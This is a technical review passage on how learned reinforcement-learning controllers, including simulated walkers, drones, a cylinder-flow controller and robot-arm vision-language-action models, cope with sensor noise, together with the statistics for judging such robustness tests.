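After a single misreading, the boat with a gain of 1 is back on course one step later, but a walking robot may never return to the path it would otherwise have taken. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this sensitivity with the Lyapunov exponent λ. A tiny initial difference between two runs changes by an average factor of e^λ per step, so it grows when λ is positive and shrinks when λ is negative.

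They trained policies with three algorithms on seven simulated tasks, three times for each combination. With TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC), λ was negative in the three simplest tasks, which included balancing a pole on a cart. In the walking, running and standing tasks, λ was positive for all three algorithms. The systems had a λ of zero when no controller acted, so the growth came from the policies' actions.

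The third algorithm, Dreamer V3, learns a model of the system and trains its policy on the model's predictions. Its λ on a walking task was 0.161, so differences grew by about 17.5% per step. At that rate, a difference of 0.0001 reaches 1 in 57 steps of a 1,000-step run. A sensor a thousand times more precise would delay this by only 43 steps. The growth is also too fast for the simple proof that Q is smooth, which requires a growth factor below about 1.01 per step when γ = 0.99.

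Rapid growth of small errors makes a run unpredictable, but it doesn't necessarily lower the average return, because a tiny random error may just replace one typical run with another. Dreamer's λ was even higher on the standing task, at 0.169, yet its average return was 973 out of 1,000. A high average can still include bad runs. In one example, a walker's total reward varied widely when its torso's starting angle changed by only 0.0005°. Young and Pugeault argue that an attacker could exploit this by repeatedly choosing the perturbations that lead to the worst runs.

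Dreamer was also trained with a penalty on the spread of its predicted futures, then tested with random sensor noise that it had not seen in training. The penalty improved the return under noise in four of six tasks and made little difference in the other two. But the exponent λ did not reliably predict where the penalty would help. On the standing task, λ fell from 0.169 to 0.065 and the return under noise stayed about the same. On the pole swing-up task, the return under noise improved even though λ rose from 0.015 to 0.024. When measured with exact sensor readings, λ describes how one small error grows, whereas continual noise adds a new error at every step and may be too large for that description to apply.

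### Smoothing without sensor noise

Training on exact readings doesn't always produce a steep policy. Many algorithms sample actions around a mean during training, so the policy's score depends on how well it handles errors in its own actions. This favours states from which the system can recover, and it trains the network to correct small deviations in the system's course. Both effects help when wrong readings cause similar errors in the actions.

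Some algorithms also add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping actions random. With two possible actions and a permanent bonus of weight α, the best policy chooses the first with probability

1/(1 + e^(−D/α))

where D is that action's advantage in Q, including future bonuses. A policy without the bonus switches abruptly when D changes sign, but this probability changes by at most 1/(4α) per unit of D. If Q changes by at most L per unit of distance, D changes by at most 2L, so a reading error of ε shifts the probability by at most Lε/(2α). For L = 2 per degree, ε = 0.01° and α = 1, that is one percentage point. The price is that the policy often chooses the worse action on purpose, 27% of the time when D = 1.

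Mysore and colleagues saw signs of such smoothing. On a simulated lunar lander, SAC, which uses an entropy bonus, scored 278 and TD3, which doesn't, scored 271, but TD3's control signal was almost five times as rough. In two of the other three tasks, SAC's signal was either close to TD3's in roughness or rougher than those of other algorithms without a bonus, so the benefit isn't general.

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, directly tested how an entropy bonus during training affects the response to sensor noise. They used the policy-gradient algorithm PPO on two chaotic systems: the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes irregular waves. Training lasted one million steps on the first and two million on the second, always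 with exact readings. They tested five levels of bonus, including zero, and trained ten networks independently at each level. The bonus shrank steadily to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the networks spent the remaining three quarters maximising the same reward.

They then added Gaussian noise of three different strengths to the readings and measured how much the cost rose, as a fraction of each network's cost without noise. On the Lorenz system, this relative rise tended to shrink as the initial bonus increased. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, it shrank up to an intermediate bonus and then grew. On each system, the product of the layer norms, which bounds the network's steepness, followed the same pattern as the relative rise in cost.

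Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues show the size of the effect only in plots, and they tested one algorithm on two systems. Dividing by the noise-free cost also favours networks that performed worse without noise. The link with the layer norms is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that lower steepness caused the improvement. Even so, the design isolates an early training choice. Networks responded differently to noise depending on how much randomness the reward encouraged at the start, even though they then spent most of their training on an identical objective.

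## How learnt controllers performed under sensor noise

Several research groups have trained controllers on exact sensor readings, then added errors to those readings and measured how far the score fell. The results range from almost no loss to complete failure, partly because the groups chose the size of their noise differently. An error of 0.1 is negligible for a sensor whose readings normally vary by 10 but overwhelming for one whose readings vary by 0.01. The size of the error is therefore more informative when given relative to the signal's normal variation, but few of the studies report it that way.

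### A controller that lost very little

When a fluid flows past a cylinder, vortices break away alternately from the two sides and increase the drag. Paris, Beneddine and Dandois (2020), in *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a network to suppress these vortices in a two-dimensional simulation. The network reads 12 pressure sensors behind the cylinder and controls two jets, one of which blows while the other sucks. The reward is the negative of the drag, minus a small penalty for lift. They used PPO-CMA, a variant of PPO that also learns how much to vary the actions during exploration. With exact readings, the controller reduced the drag by 18.4%, about as much as stopping the vortices altogether would.

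Paris and colleagues then added a newly drawn Gaussian error to every reading. In the table, "signal" means the amplitude of the pressure variation without noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Drag reduction | Share of the reduction kept |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 18.4% | 100% |
| 3 times the signal | 18.1% | 98% |
| 5.6 times the signal | 17.8% | 97% |
| 25 times the signal | 14.2% | 77% |
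| 50 times the signal | 13.1% | 71% |

The paper concludes that the controller tolerates a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.2 with negligible loss. It attributes this to feedback, which corrects the effect of a wrong action at the next step, so errors don't accumulate. It adds that it may also help that the errors are independent from one measurement to the next.

Their figures suggest that the policy itself is sensitive to errors in the sensor readings, although they infer the opposite. With noise of 5.6 times the signal, the errors in the actions were about 11 times the actions' normal variation, so the network amplified the noise in relative terms. The drag stayed low because the wrong actions did little harm.

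This may be because the flow itself filters out most of the noise. Paris and colleagues calculated that the stabilised flow responds only to slow forcing, at frequencies below about 0.15 in the paper's dimensionless units. The controller acts every 0.25 time units, so independent errors spread their power evenly over frequencies from 0 to 2. Only about 7.5% of that power is in the range to which the flow responds.

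The signal-to-noise ratio of 0.2 also makes the test look harsher than it was. Paris and colleagues measured the signal after the controller had calmed the flow, when the pressure hardly varied. Earlier, while the vortices were still breaking away and the controller was taking its largest actions, the pressure varied more, so the same noise was smaller relative to the signal.

### Large losses on simulated robots

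Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, found much larger losses on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies have to walk, swim or balance. They trained several algorithms for a million steps on exact readings, with five networks per task. They then added Gaussian noise at seven scales from 0.01 to 0.5 and ran 50 episodes at each. SAC, the ordinary algorithm in the comparison, fell to 30% of its average noise-free return.

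Saanum and colleagues don't link this figure to a particular noise scale, so we can't use it to tell how much noise SAC tolerates. They also added noise of the same scale to every number in the reading. An error that is minor for a fast-changing joint speed can be serious for a joint angle, so the relative noise differed between sensors and between tasks.

The type of task may explain much of the contrast with the cylinder, because small errors tend to grow in walking and running tasks, as Young and Pugeault found. The smoothing effect of SAC's entropy bonus evidently did not prevent large losses here.

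Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) found an effect in the same direction using *Robust Gymnasium*, their collection of more than sixty tasks for testing controllers under disturbances. In one experiment, they trained PPO to make HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, move forward. They added Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the sensor readings. Performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when training had not included noise. They show the returns only as curves, so the size of the loss is hard to compare with other studies. In another test, on a four-legged robot, errors at every 50th step lowered the return more than errors at every 100th.

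Joshi, Kapur and Kandath (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty*, used PPO to train a controller to steer a simulated drone past up to three obstacles to within 0.1 metres of a target. The controller sets the drone's velocity based on its distances from the target and the nearest obstacle, both calculated from an estimate of the drone's position. After training on exact readings, it succeeded in about 60% of 1,000 runs. The success rate fell rapidly as the random position error grew, and was close to zero at a standard deviation of 2 metres.

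An error of 2 metres is twenty times the radius of the target, so failure at that level is unsurprising. But on a real drone in a laboratory, noise with a standard deviation of just 0.1 metres was enough to make the controller miss the target in three flights out of five. The controller was also far from optimal, failing 40% of the time in simulation without any noise, so its fragility is weak evidence about how a nearly optimal drone controller would behave.

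### Random errors and lasting errors

The tests so far used errors that change independently at every step. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022), Glossop, Panerati and colleagues compared such errors with ones that persist. The controller had to balance a pole on a cart by choosing how hard to push the cart. They trained controllers without sensor noise, using the ordinary algorithms PPO and SAC as well as RARL and RAP, which train the controller against opponents that learn to disturb it. Each test consisted of 25 runs of up to 250 steps.

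All four controllers coped well with white noise on the readings, and PPO did best when the noise was strong. A false reading that lasted only two steps had no significant effect, even when it was very large. But when the reading jumped to a wrong value early in the run and stayed there, even a small jump caused a large loss. When the error rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern, the return of all four controllers quickly dropped to zero. A triangular wave, which changes direction without a sudden jump, made them fail at even smaller amplitudes. Training against opponents gave RARL and RAP no consistent advantage.

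The boat from the linear examples shows the same pattern. At a gain of 0.282, a constant error adds about six times as much to the boat's mean squared distance from the target as independent errors with the same mean square. If a run ends when the system strays too far, as it does for the pole, this difference can determine whether the run fails.

The good results under white noise are slightly less secure because Glossop and colleagues divided each run's return by the number of steps the run lasted. A pole that stands almost perfectly for 50 steps and then falls can therefore score nearly as well as one that stands for all 250, so some early falls may not show in the averages.

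The drone was even more sensitive to a constant error than to a random one. The controller trained on exact readings stopped reaching the target at a random error of about 2 metres, but a constant error of about 0.16 metres had the same effect.

Joshi and colleagues applied a 0.16-metre bias to both horizontal coordinates, so a drone that flies until its reading shows the target would come to rest √2 × 0.16 ≈ 0.23 metres away, well outside the 0.1-metre target zone. Filtering can't help, because averaging the readings leaves the bias unchanged.

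Adding random noise to the biased readings helped. In simulation, a controller trained with a small amount of noise succeeded about 35% of the time when its readings had a constant error of 0.12 metres. Its success rate rose to over 70% when the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. They then repeated the experiment on the real drone with two controllers and a bias of 0.15 metres. Without random noise, neither controller reached the target in any of five flights. With a standard deviation of 0.8 metres, both reached it every time. At 1.3 metres, only one of the ten flights succeeded.

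The rule for success probably explains why the controllers did better with random noise than without it. A run counts as a success as soon as the drone's true position is within 0.1 metres of the target. A drone with biased sensors but no random noise settles in the wrong place. Random errors make it wander, and it may eventually enter the target zone. If so, the improvement is a product of this particular task, and the method would be useless for a drone that has to hover over the target or land on it. Joshi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the controllers' tolerance of random noise, but that does not explain why noise should be better than none.

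### Robot arms that use cameras

Much of the recent testing concerns vision-language-action models, which are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as an order to move a bowl, and output a robot arm's movements. Developers usually train them to imitate recorded demonstrations, not to maximise a reward. Tests of these models therefore don't show whether reward-optimal controllers are robust, but they do show whether a high score on clean images carries over to noisy ones.

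LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for such models. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies these tasks in seven ways, including camera position, lighting, instruction wording and image quality. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), which introduces a model with a memory of past video, reports that the test has 10,030 variants, 1,601 of which involve sensor noise, and allows one attempt at each. Further results come from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), whose model expresses movements relative to what the camera shows, and from *RoboSeed* (2026), which tested a version of the model ABot-M0.

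| Model | Success rate under sensor noise |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 15.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 75.8% |
| SimpleMemVLA | 74.2% |
| MCF-Proto (from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*) | 84.0% |
| ABot-M0 with Qwen3.5-4B | 90.2% |

These figures are success rates under noise, not drops from clean performance, so a low one may reflect a model that was already weak on clean images. *RoboSeed* reports that ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of 2,000 runs on the standard tasks and, without extra training, in 90.19% of the noisy variants. This drop of 6.6 percentage points is moderate, and smaller than the 16.7-point drop across all seven kinds of variation. Image noise was also far from the worst problem for OpenVLA-OFT, whose success rate was 56.4% when the camera moved and 31.9% when the robot started in a different position.

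Under noise, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96.3% of tasks about spatial arrangement but only 63.5% of the longest tasks. Misread images have more chances to cause a failure in a long task, but the longest tasks may simply be harder, as they were for ABot-M0 even with clean images.

The category "sensor noise" includes blur as well as random changes to pixels, and *SimpleMemVLA* reports that the model handled some of these types worse than others. Zoom blur, for example, overlays enlarged and reduced copies of the image, which shifts the apparent positions of objects. This error is more like the drone's bias than like the random jitter in the drag experiment. A single success rate for the whole category can therefore hide a serious weakness to one type of error.

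### Training with noisy readings

The most obvious remedy is to include noise in training. For small errors, one can work out what this does to the controller. Suppose the controller takes the best action in each state, and that the return falls smoothly as the action moves away from the best one. An action that is off by Δ then loses about ½HΔ², where H is the curvature of Q with respect to the action. If Λ is the slope of the policy, a reading error v changes the action by about Λv. Averaged over errors with variance σ², the loss per step is therefore about

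½HΛ²σ²

For the boat at a gain of 1, ½H and Λ are both 1, and the loss is σv², as before. Training with noise adds this term to what the algorithm minimises, which tends to reduce the network's slope, especially in states where a wrong action causes a large loss. A smoothness penalty also reduces the slope, but usually without regard to H, so it may slow reactions where quick ones would have been harmless.

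Joshi and colleagues trained two more drone controllers with noise and ran all three with and without filters. The table gives approximate success rates in simulation.

| Noise in training | Exact readings | Random error of 3 m | Random error of 3 m, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 0.1 m | 72% | 56% | 70% |
| 1 m | 0% | 30% | 50% (low-pass filter only) |

Training with a little noise improved every result, including the one from the test without noise. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the noise made the drone explore more effectively. That may be right, but they trained only one controller at each noise level, so the improvement could also come from luck in training. With 1,000 runs per test, the measured success rates are accurate to about three percentage points, which means the difference between 60% and 72% is real for these two controllers.

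A network controller trained with heavy noise almost never succeeded with exact readings, but it succeeded about half the time once the random error reached 0.3 metres. With errors of 1 metre, a single reading is a poor guide to whether the drone is within 0.1 metres of the target, and the controller has no memory, so it can't average several readings. Like the biased drones, it may have come to depend on random movement to hit the target. The boat with a gain of 0.282 also did worse with exact readings than it could have, but its cost only doubled.

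Other studies found that controllers performed worse when trained with noise. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP on the cart and pole with white noise added to the sensor readings. The return dropped to nearly zero, whereas controllers trained on exact readings had tolerated white noise well. Paris and colleagues trained batches of 20 drag controllers at different noise levels, and those trained without noise seemed slightly more robust than the rest. By contrast, Gu and colleagues found that noise harmed HalfCheetah controllers less when it had also been present in training.

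Where the noise-trained controller did worse at its own noise level than the one trained on exact readings, its training fell short of the best possible result. Training with a particular noise aims to maximise the return under that noise. If the algorithm always found the maximum, its controller would do at least as well under that noise as a network of the same design trained on exact readings. Random errors make it harder to tell which actions caused a good or bad outcome, so the algorithm may settle for a poor policy. The small difference in the drag experiment could also be chance, since the study gives no clear reason why exact readings should be better for training.

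Glossop and colleagues suspected that their controllers needed more time to learn, so they doubled PPO's training to two million steps, but this did not help. They report this check for disturbances to the pole's motion, not for sensor noise, so it doesn't explain the near-zero returns. They suggest that the network can't learn the behaviour of the pole and the noise at the same time.

Developers of real robots routinely add sensor noise during training. *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used Gaussian noise for a four-legged robot and, for walking, also delayed the readings at random. *SENSE-STEP* (2026) added noise to the estimated ground forces, orientation and angular velocities of a soft robot with suction cups on its feet. Both also varied the simulated robot's physical properties, so if the real robot works in the laboratory,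 one can't tell how much the sensor noise contributed.

Choosing suitable noise for every sensor takes effort. *Roll-Drop* (Campanaro, De Martini and colleagues, 2023) replaces these choices with a single number. It uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network, while the simulated robot gathers experience. This makes the robot's actions slightly wrong in unpredictable ways, much as noisy readings would, so the network has to learn to recover. Campanaro and colleagues report an 80% success rate with up to 25% noise in the readings, and twice the robustness of the methods they compared it with. In demonstrations on a real four-legged robot, a controller trained without any randomisation failed three times in a minute and a half, while the Roll-Drop controller ran for more than four minutes without failing. These were single demonstrations, and a real robot differs from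 its simulator in more than its sensors, so the difference may not be due to sensor noise alone.

### Varying the physics

A controller can become more tolerant of noise without any sensor noise in training. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO on simulated carts whose mass, pole length and pole mass varied from run to run, then tested it with noise on both the sensor readings and the actions. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) deviation from the target state.

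| Variation in training | Error without disturbances | Error with noisy readings and actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.179 | 2.531 |
| Low | 0.148 | 0.501 |
| Medium | 0.160 | 0.629 |
| High | 0.276 | 0.347 |

Low variation cut the error under noise by 80% with no visible drawback. High variation cut it by 86% but raised the error by 54% when there were no disturbances. A designer who expects only mild noise would probably prefer low variation.

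Ordinary PPO averaged 2.531, with a standard deviation of 5.961, more than twice the average. This suggests that most runs went well and a few went very badly. The variation in training seems to have prevented those failures more than it improved the typical run. However, the test doesn't separate the effects of noisy readings from those of noisy actions.

Varying the physics changes how strongly the cart responds to a push, so it is related to the random action scaling that Venkataraman and Seiler used to increase stability margins. It also exposes the controller to larger deviations that it must learn to correct. The benefit may depend on the task. The same method had no obvious advantage when Glossop and colleagues tried it on a simulated drone, although they tested it with changed masses, noisy actions and wind, not sensor noise.

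WCPG is an algorithm that maximises the average return of the worst runs instead of all runs. When the cart's readings were noisy, it did better than training with varied physics, without needing any disturbance in training. On the drone it generally did worse than the other methods. Because it focuses on bad runs, it learns from only part of its experience, which may be a greater disadvantage when the task is hard.

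### Filters, smoother actions and fewer sensors

A filter is the most direct remedy for independent errors, because it can be added to a finished controller. For the drone trained on exact readings, a filter raised the success rate at a 3-metre error from zero to about 30%. On the real drone, with a random error of 0.1 metres, a low-pass filter and a Kalman filter each raised the same controller's successes from two in five flights to five in five. These conditions favour a filter. The simulated drone's position changes in proportion to the commanded velocity, so a simple linear model describes its motion almost exactly.

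How much filtering lowers the success rate depends on the controller that receives the filtered signal. With the controller trained with a sensor error of 0.1 metres, filtering kept the success rate near 70% at all noise levels, but at an error of 0.5 metres the same controller reached 76% without a filter. A low-pass filter also delays the signal, which reduces the phase margin.

The Kalman filter harmed the performance of the controller trained with 1 metre of noise. This controller fails on the nearly exact readings that a good filter provides, so it performed poorly with the Kalman filter throughout the tested range. Training with noise and filtering each protect against sensor noise, but a designer who combines them has to train the controller on filtered readings, or at least on errors of the size that remains after filtering.

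Other remedies make the actions smoother or more regular. Saanum and colleagues reward a controller for action sequences that are easy to compress or predict. If the actions depend less on the details of each reading, an error in the reading should matter less. Their LZ-SAC algorithm measures regularity with an ordinary data-compression program, and their SPAC algorithm uses a network that learns to predict the next action.

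LZ-SAC kept 28% of its noise-free return and SAC kept 30%, yet LZ-SAC had the highest return of all the algorithms at every noise level. If both percentages refer to the same noise, LZ-SAC's noise-free return must have been at least 7% higher than SAC's. Most of LZ-SAC's advantage may therefore come from better learning rather than a better response to noise.

SPAC lost a smaller share of its return than either. But without noise, it achieved only about 75% of LZ-SAC's return on the hopping, running and walking tasks, and under the strongest noise its return was about the same as SAC's. A controller with a lower return without noise has less return to lose, so the share it keeps is a poor basis for choosing between remedies.

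There is less evidence on how smoothness penalties perform under random sensor noise. Mysore and colleagues found in their drone experiment that the penalty increased tracking error, but they did not test the effect of adding errors to the readings. Zhang and colleagues penalised shifts in the action probabilities, but they designed this penalty for worst-case errors. According to the formula ½HΛ²σ², any reduction in slope should help under random noise, provided that the controller still takes nearly the right action on exact readings.

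In lexicographic training, the method of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, the designer decides in advance how much noise-free return to give up for robustness. For the boat, accepting a 4% higher cost with exact readings lowers the cost at σv = 3σw from 10 to about 7.0. Where several policies have the same noise-free return, as with the boat's two identical sensors, the method may reduce the loss from noise without giving up any of that return.

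Removing sensors can make a controller either more or less robust to noise. Paris and colleagues developed a training method that discards readings the controller doesn't need. With exact readings, five well-placed sensors were enough to reduce drag by about 18%. Dropping a useless sensor should help, since it can only add noise. But when several sensors measure much the same thing, their errors can cancel, and removing some of them loses part of that benefit. If the controller gave equal weight to 12 such readings with independent errors, cutting them to five would increase the typical error of the average by a factor of √(12/5), or about 1.55. The earlier noise tests used all 12 sensors, so they don't show whether the smaller set is equally robust.

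### When losses were small

How long a sensor error lasts strongly affects how much harm it does, because an error does little harm if it reverses before the system has had time to respond. The best evidence comes from comparisons that changed only the noise. Four differently trained controllers for the cart and pole tolerated rapid random errors and brief false readings but failed under errors that rose and fell in slow waves. The drone controller trained on exact readings tolerated random errors far larger than the constant error that made it fail.

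Large random errors can also be harmless when wrong actions barely reduce the reward. A small H can offset a large Λ, as it did in the drag experiment, where the settled flow hardly responded to rapid mistakes and feedback corrected the slower ones. In the walking and running tasks, small differences tend to grow, and the average losses were large. This comparison is weaker because the studies also differed in algorithm, noise size and scoring method.

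How much performance a controller loses to sensor noise also depends on the precision the task demands. A position error of 0.15 metres made the drone miss a zone with a radius of 0.1 metres, but it would hardly have mattered if the drone had only had to arrive within a metre of its target. A performance loss measured on one task therefore can't be assumed to apply to another, even with the same robot and sensors.

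A controller's score without noise did not reliably predict its performance with noise. Among the algorithms that Saanum and colleagues compared, those with higher returns on exact readings lost a larger share of their return under noise. The drone controller with the worst score on exact readings, close to zero, did better at an error of 2 metres than the unfiltered controller that scored 60% on exact readings. Training with a little noise, or a little variation in the physics, sometimes improved the score both with and without noise. In those cases, the original controller was too far from optimal for a trade-off between the two scores to apply.

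## What a test with random noise establishes

To test a controller with random noise, an engineer adds errors to its readings, runs it many times and averages the returns. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines the target of a robot test as the mean performance over a stated distribution of environments. For sensor noise, that distribution covers the starting states, the disturbances and the sensor errors, so the test estimates

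J = E[return | this controller, this simulator or machine, these starting states, this noise]

If the returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent runs typically differs from J by s/√n. The earlier cart controller that drops the pole halfway through one run in fifty has J = 495 and s = 35, so a test of 25 runs is typically off by 7 points. About 60% of such tests contain no failures, so they show a perfect score and overestimate J.

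Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Binary Success* that tests on real robot arms often consist of only 10 to 60 runs. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated test suite for robots, reports that a success rate near 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 30 percentage points in either direction with ten runs, and about 10 points with 100 runs.

More runs narrow the interval around J, but J applies only to the conditions tested. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the same policy failed all eight runs from the same starting positions. Simulated results can be too low or too high. Abuelsamen's (2026) survey of robot hands, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated runs and 47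 of 50 on the real arm. J also depends on the starting states. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) describes cart-and-pole tests that all began from a single state, so the results don't cover a pole that starts at a greater tilt.

People usually want to know more than J, and each further conclusion needs extra evidence.

### Judging a loss against a baseline

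Some of the increase in a controller's cost under noise may be unavoidable, so an increase alone doesn't show that the controller is fragile. When σv = σw, noise doubles the cost for the boat from the linear examples at a gain of 1, but 62% of that increase is unavoidable. At σv = 3σw, the best gain is 0.282. The boat's cost at that gain is 72% higher with the noise than without it, yet no controller does better at that noise level.

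Outside the linear case, the noise-optimal controller is rarely known. One can still put limits on the excess loss. The noise-optimal controller earns at least as much as any controller that someone has tried under the same noise, and no more than the highest noise-free return. If R is the return under noise of the controller being assessed, then

best return found under the noise − R ≤ excess loss ≤ highest noise-free return − R

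Measuring a controller's excess loss can show whether it is robust, without any theory. With a random position error of 3 metres, the drone controller trained on exact readings almost never reached its target, while a controller trained with a little noise and given a filter reached it in about 70% of runs. The first controller's excess loss was therefore about 70 percentage points or more.

The evidence is weaker for the simulated walkers and swimmers that Saanum and colleagues tested. SAC lost most of its return under noise, but all the controllers in the comparison had trained on exact readings. A controller trained on noisy readings might have done far better, or the noise might have hidden too much of the state for any controller to do so.

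A good stand-in for the noise-optimal controller should have access to past readings, as that controller does. The simplest candidate is the original controller with a filter in front of it. A network with memory, trained under the test noise, would take more work. If the stand-in does worse than the original, as the noise-trained controllers for the cart and pole did, the lower limit on the excess loss is zero, but the original may still be far from the best.

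### Carrying a result over to another noise

Which of two controllers performs better can depend on the type of noise, even when the size of the noise is the same. A constant bias of 3σw adds 9σw² to the boat's cost at any gain, so a low gain gives no protection against it.

| Gain | Cost under independent errors, σv = 3σw | Cost under a constant bias of 3σw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.282 | 3.54 | 11.06 |

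An engineer who tested only with independent errors would choose the lower gain, and would regret it if the real sensor were merely misaligned.

Many real errors lie between these extremes because they drift. Let each error be ρ times the previous one plus a fresh random part, with the overall standard deviation still σv. The boat's cost is then

E[x²] = 1/(k(2 − k)) + (σv²/σw²) · k/(2 − k) · (1 + (1 − k)ρ)/(1 − (1 − k)ρ)

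The standard deviation of the noise is not enough to choose between k = 1 and k = 0.282. When σv = 3σw, the cost at k = 1 is 10 for any ρ. At k = 0.282, the cost climbs from 3.54 to 11.06 as ρ goes from 0 to 1, and it passes 10 at ρ ≈ 0.956, where an error takes about 15 minutes to fade to half its size. The lower gain is better if errors fade faster than that, and k = 1 is better if they fade more slowly, as a drift with the day's temperature probably would.

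The shape of the distribution also matters. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested four trained networks on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without exceeding a budget for unsafe behaviour. They ran each network 10,000 times at each setting and counted a run as a failure if the robot missed the goal or exceeded the budget. TRPO is a policy-gradient algorithm similar to PPO, and the constrained versions also penalise unsafe behaviour during training. The 10% noise level is relative to the range of each reading or action.

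| Training algorithm | Failures without noise | 10% Gaussian noise on actions | 10% Gaussian noise on actions and readings | 10% uniform noise on actions and readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.6% | 10.4% | 47.9% | 32.2% |
| PPO, constrained | 7.8% | 8.1% | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| TRPO | 12.3% | 11.8% | 37.9% | 28.0% |
| TRPO, constrained | 2.9% | 3.0% | 68.2% | 48.3% |

Noise on the actions alone made almost no difference, so the noisy readings probably caused nearly all of the damage. Gaussian noise caused more failures than uniform noise for every network. Part of this gap may arise because two noises labelled with the same level needn't be equally strong. A uniform error between −0.1 and 0.1, for example, has a standard deviation of only 0.058.

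A controller that tolerates one noise level may still fail at a higher one, because its return can collapse suddenly. When Glossop added a constant error to the force pushing the cart, rather than to the sensor readings, the PPO controller kept its return until the error exceeded 5 newtons. A test that stopped at 4 newtons would have shown little effect.

All of these noises are random, and random errors seldom happen to point in the direction that does the most harm.

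### Average cost and failure rate

Suppose the boat fails if it ever strays more than 6σw from its target. At a gain of 1, its position at each step is the latest push from the current minus the latest sensor error. If both are Gaussian, the position is also Gaussian, with variance σw² + σv², from which we can calculate the chance of failure.

| Sensor noise | Average cost | Chance of failure per minute | Average time to failure |
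|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Almost 1,000 years |
| σv = σw | 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | About a month |
| σv = 3σw | 10 | 5.8% | About 17 minutes |

Noise that doubles the average cost makes failure about 11,000 times as likely, but a test could easily miss this. At σv = σw, fifty runs of 200 steps, or about a week of operation in total, have an 80% chance of containing no failures.

Such a test would give the average cost to within a few percent, but calculating the failure rate from it also requires knowing the shape of the error distribution far from its centre. If the sensor errors are uniform instead of Gaussian, with the same standard deviation of σw, the average cost is still 2 but the chance of failure is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per minute, roughly one-eighteenth of the Gaussian figure.

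Sensor errors that give the same cost can give very different failure rates. At a gain of 1, independent errors of 3σw and a constant bias of 3σw both give a cost of 10. The boat is beyond 6σw in 5.8% of minutes under the independent errors, but in only 0.13% under the bias, because the bias holds it at 3σw and the current has to push it another 3σw in the same direction. Lowering the gain to 0.282 cuts the rate to 0.14% under the independent errors, but raises it to 1.8% under the bias.

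Some scoring rules make failures even harder to see. With Glossop's per-step average, SAC scored higher than other controllers under strong constant errors in the action because it failed sooner. A separate safety score can also mislead. GS and colleagues tested a PPO controller for a simulated car, which broke its safety budget in 19.5% of runs without noise and 14.6% with 5% noise on the readings. The noise appeared to make the car safer, but the share of runs in which it failed its task rose from zero to 70%. GS and colleagues recommend counting a run as failed if either thing goes wrong, which gives a failure rate of 74.5% with noise.

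### Runs without a failure

What does a clean record prove? If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. A larger p would make a clean record even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
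|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The boat's true failure rate at σv = σw is 0.44% per run of 200 steps, well below the upper limit of 5.8% given by 50 runs without a failure. Some authors use two-sided intervals, which give a higher limit. For example, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that 20 successes in 20 runs imply a success rate of at least 83.2%, so the failure rate could be as high as 16.8%.

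The limit applies to one run of the tested length. If the chance of failure is the same every minute, a limit of 5.8% over 200 minutes allows up to a 35% chance of failure over a day.

If some runs fail, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson limit, the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that few failures or fewer. GS and colleagues accept a controller only if this limit is at most 5% at each of nine combinations of noise on the readings and the actions. To be 90% confident about all nine limits together, they allow each one only a 1.1% chance of being too low. They rejected a car controller that failed in 4.6% of its 10,000 noise-free runs, because its upper limit was 5.1%. The nine limits don't apply to noise levels between the tested combinations or to other noise distributions.

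A guarantee for the average return is much harder to obtain than one for the failure rate, because rare disastrous runs could lower the true average a lot without appearing in the sample. GS and colleagues calculated one from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that returns lie within a known range. A PPO controller averaged 26.5 over 10,000 runs, but the guaranteed lower limit was −273.5. This gap of 300 corresponds to an assumed range of 20,000 between the best and worst possible returns. Counting failures gives a tighter guarantee because each run can contribute only 0 or 1.

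The formula also requires independent runs. *Physical AI* points out that runs on a real robot may share a setup, an operator or a long period of continuous operation. In tests of sensor noise, they often share the sensor too. If each sensor leaves the factory with its own fixed bias, 300 runs with one sensor test many values of the random jitter but only one value of the bias, so they can't support a limit of 1% for the whole production line.

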